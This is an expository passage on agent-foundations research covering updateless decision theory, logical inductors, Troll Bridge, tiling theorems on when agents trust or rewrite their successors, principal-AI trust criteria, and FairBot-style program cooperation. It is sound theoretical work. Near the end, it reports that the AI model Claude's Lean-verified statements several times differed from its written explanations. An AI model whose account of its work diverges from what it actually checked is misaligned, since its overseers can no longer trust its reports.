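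Predicting well can even be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein attribute to Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who knows that the other player, a proof-based agent, is an excellent predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply.

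### Updateless decision theory

The "UDT" in modal UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai was partly trying to reconstruct a theory that Yudkowsky had been slow to publish. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent money, so evidential and causal decision theory both refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so UDT pays.

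UDT has two versions. Let π* be the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and let E be the expected value according to the agent's beliefs before any observation. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(payoff | π*(o) = a).

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(payoff | π* = π).

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 with a red and a green button. The agent presses one, loses its memory of doing so, is told that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose UDT 1.0 gives probability q to pressing green in the other round. Then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below ⅓. It can do this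 in both rounds and get $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies directly and always presses green.

UDT 1.1 settles every later response in one enormous calculation, which conflicts with the Vingean principle. Both versions also need sensible expectations conditional on actions that the agent may never take.

### Choosing with a logical inductor

A logical inductor seems well suited to supply these expectations because it can assign probabilities to the possible outputs of a program, including the agent's own program. But Garrabrant described two obstacles in 2017.

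The first is the five-and-ten problem again. Suppose that each day the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff conditional on taking the 5 and conditional on taking the 10, then takes the option with the higher estimate. The actual payoffs are 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10, yet some logical inductors lead the agent to take the 5 in the limit.

A logical inductor can lead an agent to take the 5 instead of the 10 if a single trader starts with most of the market's money. The trader bets that the payoff will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and about 0 if it takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the first bet is accurate. The market cancels the second bet because its condition wasn't met, and the trader gets its money back and can make the same bets the next day. A logical inductor's guarantees come from traders who profit by correcting bad prices, but no trader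 can profit by correcting the price for taking the 10 while the market keeps cancelling those bets.

In this example, the inductor could use proofs, because PA proves what each bill pays. The example stands in for cases where the agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

One response is to force the agent to explore. If the market's probability that it will take an action falls below some small ε, it takes that action. The agent then gathers evidence about both bills and learns to take the 10, except on a fraction of days no larger than about ε. The drawback is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once.

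Exploration also causes a less obvious problem. An action taken to explore can have different effects from the same action taken on purpose, particularly when others are trying to predict the agent. Suppose the agent gets the value of the bill it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gives to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its probability on a given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent therefore always finds that the 10 pays 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and gets little more than 10. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, since the opponent can't predict its exploratory defections.

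The second obstacle is that the agent can't be updateless about the results of its own computations. Suppose the agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. The agent takes either the 5 or the 10 and gets the value of that bill. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely and the predictor is accurate, this policy averages 57.5, against 10 for always taking the 10. But the agent always takes the 10, because it gets no bonus when it sees a 0, and when it sees a 1 it can't change what it would have done on a 0.

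Poker players face this problem when they play some strong hands like weak ones to keep their opponents guessing. UDT would solve it by using the beliefs the agent had before it learned the bit to choose a policy. However, a logical inductor doesn't update its prices by conditioning on what it has learned, so it has no prior in the usual sense to go back to. Its early prices may also be very poor.

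### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and forced exploration share another problem. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) illustrates it with a story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if PA proves that the payoff of crossing is high enough.

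Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It must then have found a proof that crossing has some better payoff. PA has proved two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves B, and the agent stays off the bridge.

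One reader found this reasoning sane, since an agent that needs a proof before it crosses would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that such an agent can't cross, but objected to its certainty that the bridge would explode if it did. Someone considering a chess move shouldn't reject it because only a mad player would make it and a mad player's later moves would be terrible, since they can't tell whether the move is mad until they work out what it does.

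The objection is stronger for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that a probabilistic version of the chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If PA proved B, the agent would expect −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of the rule, and the bridge would explode. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of B. The agent is then certain that crossing is bad, no matter how likely it thinks its logic is to be sound. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. This seems plainly wrong, because the agent should weigh a small risk against a gain of 10.

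Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 per crossing, then discover the Löbian argument and never choose to cross again. So agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule allows this new one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar example, without the troll, against Garrabrant's idea that proof length might help identify genuine logical counterfactuals. Demski also considered the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it.

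### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) never refers to counterfactual rewards, meaning those the unchosen options would have given. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses one of finitely many options, estimates that option's reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

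- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has good reason to reject any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. Rejecting means estimating less than the hypothesis promises. If the agent does this infinitely often, it must also have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

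An agent can choose among its options by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth, but every hypothesis also receives an allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

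In the five-and-ten problem, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, suppose one hypothesis always recommends taking the 10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test of it yields that reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From then on, the agent has to estimate a reward of 1, and to avoid overestimating, it has to take the 10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A BRIA can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more without testing it, whereas a trader in a logical inductor can sustain a false claim about the 10 because the claim is never tested.

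Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If an efficient program can identify an option in each round that guarantees at least some amount, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. This result also applies to a problem on which any deterministic agent that knows all logical facts fails. One option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer to switch, but a BRIA learns to take the ½.

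A similar theorem covers options whose rewards are too hard for the agent to predict. If digits far along in the binary expansion of π look random to the agent, it learns to assign a value of ½ to a bet that pays 1 when such a digit is 1.

These guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the limit. A BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time bound generally needs slightly more time than that bound. It also has to explore, so if a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for a disastrous action, the agent has to keep trying that action, though less and less often. Because a BRIA aims only at the current round's reward, the theory doesn't make it updateless. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give a BRIA the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor.

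The theory also applies to games, where each player's reward depends on the other's choice. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the payoff of 1 guaranteed by defecting. By the folk theorem for BRIAs, if a pattern of joint play gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as we like. Conversely, any two BRIAs that consider at least the simplest hypotheses each get at least their maximin payoff in the long run.

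Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time. In the older folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate for fear of later punishment, but BRIAs ignore the future. They can cooperate only if testing defection turns out badly. With payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, defection must average no more than about 2 in the tests, so the other player has to defect in at least roughly half of those rounds. The theorem shows that some pairs of agents are matched in this way, but not that two BRIAs designed separately would be. Other pairs end up with barely more than 1 each.

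## Trusting later beliefs and successors under probability

In the proof-based theory, a successor acted only on what it had proved, so an agent that could trust its successor's proofs could also trust its actions. An agent that uses probabilities needs these two kinds of trust separately. It relies on its later beliefs when it puts off a hard question until it has had more time to think, and on its later actions when it leaves a decision open instead of settling it now through a commitment or a change to its own code. Logical induction provides trust in later beliefs, but trust in later actions has been much harder to get.

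### What an inductor expects of its own later prices

In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that a search will turn up a glove. Finding it would raise the probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 90%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 30%. The detective's current probability must be the average of these, 60%. This follows from the rules of probability as long as beliefs change only by conditioning on evidence. A logical inductor also changes its prices by computing for longer, so the same guarantee requires a separate theorem.

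The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved is about quantities between 0 and 1 that the theory determines but the inductor may not know yet, such as the scaled output of a long computation or one of the inductor's own future prices. Let Eₙ(X) be the inductor's expectation of X on day n, which it works out from its prices for sentences like "X is greater than ½". Let m be a later day, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ, that a program can compute from n in time polynomial in m. For any sequence of quantities Xₙ that an efficient program can write down,

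Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. So today's expectation matches what the inductor expects to expect later. In the same way, today's price of a sentence matches today's expectation of its later price.

A trader can profit from any lasting mismatch between a sentence's current price and its expected later price. Suppose φ costs 40 cents today, but the market expects it to cost 60 cents on day m. The trader buys a share of φ for 40 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever φ costs on day m. It can build this promise from shares in sentences about the later price. On day m, it sells its share of φ and uses the money to cover the promise, keeping 20 cents whatever the later price is.

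The self-trust theorem goes further and covers what the inductor believes now on the assumption that it will later believe something else. Roughly,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p,

again with an error that shrinks to 0. Suppose an inductor thinks φ is unlikely. If we ask it how likely φ is on the assumption that it will later price φ above 95 cents, it will still answer at least 95%.

### Why the threshold has to be soft

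Taken literally, this formula is false. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ on day m is below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, so the probability of χ given such a price is 0.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "the later price is above p" with a weight, w, that rises gradually. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ for some small positive δ, and in proportion between the two. If 1(φ) stands for 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem states that

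Eₙ(1(φ) × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

with the same vanishing error.

Let δ be 0.01. On late days, the price of χ is extremely close to 50 cents. If p is 0.5, the weight is close to 0 whichever side of 50 cents the price falls on, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. If p is 0.48, the weight is 1 in both cases. The inductor can't predict which side the price will fall on, so it gives χ a probability of about 50%, which is above 48%. An inductor can therefore do better than its later version on a paradoxical sentence if we give it the exact later price, but not if we give it only the fact that the price is very close to 50 cents.

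The corresponding statement for a proof-based agent is □φ → φ, which PA proves only for sentences it already proves. The self-trust theorem can apply even to sentences the inductor now thinks are probably false, because it requires only that sentences given a high probability later be true often enough, by the inductor's present estimate, to justify that probability. The theorem also allows a margin of error, and Armstrong observed in 2013 that a small loss of precision is enough to stop Löb's derivation.

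If φ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that the inductor assigns a low probability to pricing φ above 95 cents on day m. As with the inductor's trust in PA, this doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because it covers only one day at a time.

The "later self" in these theorems is a mathematical object, the sequence of prices that the inductor's program defines. The theorems don't justify trusting what the inductor's computer displays tomorrow, since a hardware fault could corrupt the calculation. Like the other guarantees of logical induction, they don't specify a day by which the trust will be sound.

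### From later beliefs to later actions

Sam Eisenstat used these theorems in a restricted tiling result from 2018. An agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, forever, and a known formula turns the whole sequence of choices into a utility. Each day, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of choosing 0 and of choosing 1, assuming it will keep using the same method afterwards, and takes the option with the higher estimate.

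The formula must be continuous, which means that for any given margin, some finite number of early choices settles the utility to within that margin. This excludes the goal behind the procrastination paradox, which is to press a button at some time, because pressing it extremely late and never pressing it begin with the same long run of choices but have different utilities. Continuity also makes late choices almost irrelevant, so any two methods of choosing would eventually look equally good. To avoid this trivial result, Eisenstat's theorem rescales the utility each day by a bound on how much the remaining choices can still change it.

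Let B be any other method of choosing whose choices an efficient program can work out in advance. The agent could let B choose for the next k days and then take over again. For a fixed k, and under an assumption about the agent's estimates, its expected gain from doing so shrinks to 0 or becomes negative as time passes, so the agent comes to trust its own future choices at least as much as B's.

The assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will choose. This has to hold even if B made as many as k of the most recent choices. The estimates also have to converge at a rate that an efficient program can bound.

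For k = 3, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose B has chosen on the first two days. On the third day, the agent would expect at least as much from its own choice as from B's, because it takes whichever action has the higher expectation.
2. Today's expectations match what the agent expects to expect on the third day. So today it already expects at least as much from letting B choose for two days as for three.
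3. The same reasoning shows that one day of B is at least as good as two, and that no days of B are at least as good as one.

Trust in later beliefs does the main work here, at step 2.

### What the result leaves out

Because the utility is a known formula, the agent can calculate what the other action would have earned. This lets it handle the five-and-ten problem and learn to cross Troll Bridge. But the formula can't properly represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Looking back, the agent holds the prediction fixed and finds that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. So it learns to take both and usually finds the closed box empty.

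An agent could instead condition on its own choices, which would reflect the predictor's response. But a particular sequence of 20 choices may have a probability of about one in a million. Conditioning on that sequence means dividing by its probability, which magnifies every error in the prices.

The assumption about "whatever I choose" is also demanding, because the agent needs sound estimates for histories in which B made the choices, though it may never have behaved like B. This is the same difficulty as with untested actions, and it is especially serious for an agent considering rewriting its own code.

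The assumption fails completely in some environments. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent will choose and 1 for the other action. The agent can't predict its own choice, so it expects ½ from each particular action, but it expects 0 from "whatever I choose". The agent has good reason to rewrite itself if the environment will keep simulating the old version.

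The result also covers only about as many days as the agent can remember. In the theorem, every trader gets a list of the agent's past choices, because otherwise the traders might never find the sentences that describe the agent's actual situation. An agent might instead remember only its last 100 choices and represent the earlier ones as "whatever my method chose". If B then takes over for much longer than 100 days, the later agent will have forgotten B's first choices and will assume it made them itself. Its expectations will be about a history that didn't happen, so today's agent has no reason to adopt them.

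The proof also replaces "what B does" with an explicit list of 0s and 1s, so the agent must be able to simulate B in advance. This excludes any B that consults the inductor's future prices and, in practice, any B that reacts to a complicated environment. The agent can turn down simple replacements, but the theorem doesn't help it judge a successor as capable as itself, which is the case the Vingean principle is about.

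Finally, the number of days, k, is fixed. Each step of the proof adds an error that eventually vanishes, but if k grew over time, new errors would keep appearing, and there might never be a day when all of them were small. An error of 0.001 per step is harmless over ten steps but can outweigh any benefit over a thousand. When that happens, the agent doesn't start a long task that it knows steady effort would finish, because it doubts that it would keep going. Fallenstein argued for proofs in 2013 because their reliability doesn't fall as the number of steps grows, an advantage that Eisenstat's result doesn't recover.

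### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given a range of possible modifications to the other, it doesn't prefer to make any of them. The two may be the same agent at different moments, or a human and an AI system. The 2025 theorems are about a UDT agent, which judges its responses by the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

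Some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning they fix in advance how it will respond to other observations. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot can solder a new connection into its own circuits or only pretend to do so.

The first theorem covers UDT 1.1 and assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good replacement without it. For example, the robot can pretend to solder and later do, without being forced, what the soldering would have made it do. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it chooses its complete policy at once, so it has no later decisions to trust.

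For UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, the second theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, taken on its own, is at least as good as the agent's response. The example of the red and green buttons violates the assumption, because pressing green is part of the best policy but a poor choice for an agent that expects to press red the other time. Such an agent could gain by forcing itself to press green.

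Policy Fairness implies that the agent's policy has an equally good replacement without self-modification. If Policy Coordination also holds, each response in the replacement is as good as the agent's own response, so a self-modifying action is never strictly best. Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with this proof because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, rather than from any reasoning about how it makes them.

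The third theorem does include such reasoning. Suppose the robot is in a workshop, where it can solder a connection that will make it turn right at a fork in the road. Consider every pair made up of a workshop action that isn't self-modifying and an action at the fork. The best pair is the one with the highest expected utility. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force another self-modification.
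- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot will turn right anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the robot supposes that at the fork it will take "whichever action belongs to the best pair", its best workshop action is worth at least as much as the best pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The robot is certain that the fork action with the highest expected utility on its own is also the one in the best pair.
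- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The robot is certain that at the fork it will take the action with the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which action that is.

The proof compares soldering with the best alternative in the workshop.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot turns right.
2. This is at most the value of the best workshop action that isn't self-modifying, given that the robot turns right.
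3. That is at most the value of the best pair, since turning right is only one of the possible actions at the fork.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best workshop action, given that the robot takes "whichever fork action belongs to the best pair".
5. By Action Coordination, the robot can replace this condition with "whichever fork action has the highest expected utility".
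6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will do this, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of the best workshop action that isn't self-modifying, and soldering is worth no more than that.

The robot reaches this conclusion without knowing which way it will turn, so the theorem seems to satisfy the Vingean principle.

### Knowing what a choice is worth before making it

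Faith in Joint Argmax is a much stronger assumption than it may appear. Suppose the robot's expected utility is 10 if it turns right and 6 if it turns left, whatever it does in the workshop. It hasn't finished comparing these figures, and is only 75% sure that the comparison will favour turning right. So it expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 9 from "whichever is best". If it solders the connection, it is sure to turn right, which is worth 10, so it prefers to modify itself.

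The assumption excludes this case by requiring the robot to expect at least 10 from a comparison whose result it doesn't know. Demski and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and call the requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Their objection seems right, because an agent that knows exactly how well it will choose has usually done most of the reasoning needed to choose.

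A variant in the paper's appendix requires this faith only for one choice at a time. But the agent must then be certain that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another, which is also a strong requirement.

The third theorem also places expectations inside other expectations, so the agent needs consistent probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues could supply them, but no program can run it. Demski and colleagues think the limit of one forced response could be relaxed considerably. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

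### Making a logical inductor updateless

A logical inductor has computable beliefs about its own beliefs, so Demski and colleagues propose it as the basis for a more realistic theorem. The main difficulty is again that UDT would have to act on the inductor's early prices, which are poor.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows what they would like an inductor to do. The stakes are still $10 and $100, but the coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing these same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if it is below 10/11. If the chance of receiving the $100 instead depends on how likely the agent was to pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it could have seen, the best policy is to pay every time.

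So UDT uses evidence when the predictor takes the same evidence into account. If an inductor could treat the results of its own thinking this way, it would rely on its poor early prices only where it had good reason to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make an inductor do this.

They also need to say what such an agent observes. UDT weighs every possible observation by its probability. For an agent that learns by thinking, an observation would have to include its complete list of prices. But a sentence stating all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence on that day's list, so the inductor has no price for it.

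Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, supplies these missing prices. It rounds the possible price lists so that there are finitely many for each day, and follows two main rules:

- Given that a later day's price list is Q, the price of φ is whatever Q lists for φ.
- Today's price of φ is the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by today's probabilities for those lists.

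The inductor can then treat a change in its prices as an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list. Its trust in its later beliefs is now exact, apart from rounding. The paradoxical sentence χ still causes some difficulty. A complete price list shows whether the price of χ is below 50 cents, and so settles whether χ is true, but the first rule still gives χ its listed price. The rule works only because the inductor hasn't had time to work out from such a long sentence whether χ is true.

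The rules also allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then have given probability 0 to every change in its prices. Demski and colleagues suggest two further requirements. The expectation of a sum should equal the sum of the expectations, and belief in a general statement should carry over to each of its instances, however long. They conjecture that some version of these requirements would let UDT 1.0 work with an inductor and lead to more realistic tiling theorems. Demski's earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for inductors, but no tiling theorem.

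### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 working note, tries to weaken the assumption that Demski and colleagues found too strong. The note is an unreviewed web page with no named author, so its longer proofs call for some caution.

Its first result is that if Faith in Joint Argmax falls short by ε, self-modification is better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the other steps in the proof add no error. In the robot's case, the shortfall is 10 − 9 = 1, and soldering gains exactly 1.

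Suppose the agent faces the same two decisions repeatedly and learns as a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA). For each pair of actions, one hypothesis recommends that pair and promises a reward slightly below that pair's value. A BRIA can't keep rejecting a hypothesis whose recommendations earn the rewards it promises, so the agent's average reward approaches the value of the best pair.

Mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add their own errors. For these to vanish on average as well, the agent has to learn accurate values for its actions and have reliable beliefs about which action is better. The note then offers several ways to complete the argument:

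- The agent's response to one observation may carry no information about its response to the other, and one workshop action may be best whatever the agent does at the fork. The first part is a strong condition, because both responses come from the same decision procedure.
- A weaker condition requires only that the workshop action the agent actually chooses be best for every action at the fork. This guarantees tiling only in situations that meet the condition, and the agent may miss the best overall policy.
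- The agent may commit to trying every pair infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It needn't carry out an irreversible modification to do this. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it can learn what soldering is worth by pretending to solder and then turning right. But it still has to try any disastrous pairs, and an agent that faces the decision only once can't learn this way.

A guarantee about averages is also weak protection against self-modification. If the agent's error is 1 on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 on all others, the average error goes to 0. But the agent may prefer to rewrite itself on any of the infinitely many rounds where the error is 1, and one irreversible rewrite is enough to lose the properties the theorem was meant to preserve.

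### When one inductor should trust another

The working note assumes that the successor uses the same prices as its predecessor. Demski has meanwhile turned to trust between two different reasoners. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. The question is when one inductor should trust the other. Demski has given updateless decision theory a lower priority to get closer to what happens at AI companies.

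*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) provides a possible criterion for when a principal should hand decisions over to an agent. If the two have the same values and face the same problems, the principal should be willing to hand over every decision exactly when it totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that if the principal learns that the agent's expectation of a quantity is at least t, the principal's own expectation of that quantity becomes at least t.

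A choice between an uncertain payoff X and a sure payoff t shows why total trust is necessary. The agent takes X whenever it expects X to be at least t. The principal can prefer letting the agent choose over always taking t only if the principal thinks X is worth at least t, on average, when the agent takes it.

The self-trust theorem has the same form, except that it uses a soft threshold and allows a vanishing error, so an inductor comes close to totally trusting its own later beliefs. The paper finds that handing every decision to an agent requires near-perfect agreement on values, but handing over particular kinds of decision can be reasonable even with moderate disagreement if the agent knows sufficiently more than the principal.

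Two separate inductors have no such general reason to trust each other. An unpublished theorem reportedly shows that one comes to trust the other on questions where it gets enough feedback. But for a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute, such as "PA is consistent", one inductor's price may settle at 90 cents and the other's at 20. Neither has a reason to defer, even if the other has run for much longer. This is a serious limitation if there is little feedback on the questions that matter most, such as moral ones.

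The post *what comes with cheap math* describes a project with Anson Berns that applies the total-trust criterion to logical inductors and looks for constructions that meet or fail it. The project uses the AI model Claude to develop arguments and check them in Lean. Several times, the statement verified in Lean differed from the one in the written explanation. The model of trust implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and does not account for self-fulfilling predictions.

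Probabilistic methods have therefore restored an agent's trust in its own later beliefs, through a theorem about a program that could in principle run, but they haven't yet restored trust in later actions to the same degree. In 2013, Fallenstein's chain of proof systems let an agent approve an endless line of successors without predicting their choices, provided that a finite check could expose any failure of the goal. No published theorem shows that a computable agent can do the same if it chooses by expected utility and is uncertain about the results of its own calculations.

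## Cooperating by proof with a program one can read

Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, also lets two programs cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can read the other's source code. Each player submits a program, which takes the other program's code as input and outputs the player's move. As before, players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3.

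The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. J. V. Howard described such a program in 1988, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named it CliqueBot. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea to introduce program equilibrium, a pair of programs in which neither player can earn more by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because they earn 2 each, while a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

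CliqueBot is fragile, though. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the same program in another language, the two programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of CliqueBots to resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but then the designer would have to assess every opponent in advance. It could also simulate the opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

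### FairBot

FairBot's move depends on what the opponent does, not on how its code is written. FairBot cooperates with a program X if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", and otherwise defects. For now, we assume there is no limit on how long it can search for a proof.

Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so two FairBots seem to be stuck. Suppose the two have different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

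1. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B, so PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A, so PA ⊢ □A → B.
3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining these gives PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.
6. So PA proves both A and B. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Mutual defection had seemed just as possible, but cooperation is favoured because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and doesn't need one to defect.

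FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, X does cooperate. So no program can get 3 against FairBot, and two FairBots are in program equilibrium with a payoff of 2 each.

No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, even by switching to defection at the last moment. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither answer can affect the other, so causal decision theory recommends printing "defect". But a program that did this would have different code from FairBot, and the other FairBot would have found no proof that the program cooperates, so it would have defected too.

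The two FairBots don't have to use the same proof system, as long as both systems share a part in which the argument works. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme case in which a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". But the false axiom makes the first FairBot exploitable. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. That opponent always defects, but the first FairBot proves that the opponent cooperates, and so cooperates with it.

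### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold could say the virus is cooperating because it hasn't mutated into something worse, but few people would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

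Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

The condition about DefectBot excludes programs that cooperate with everyone. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", and let P be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot".

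1. PA proves that DefectBot always defects. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA also proved the opposite, which would make PA inconsistent.
2. PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes the DefectBot test.
3. PA can verify that the proof in step 2 exists. PrudentBot then needs only a proof of F, so PA ⊢ □F → P.
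4. By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ □P → F.
5. Steps 3 and 4 have the same form as the statements about two FairBots, so the same argument gives PA ⊢ F ∧ P. Both programs cooperate.

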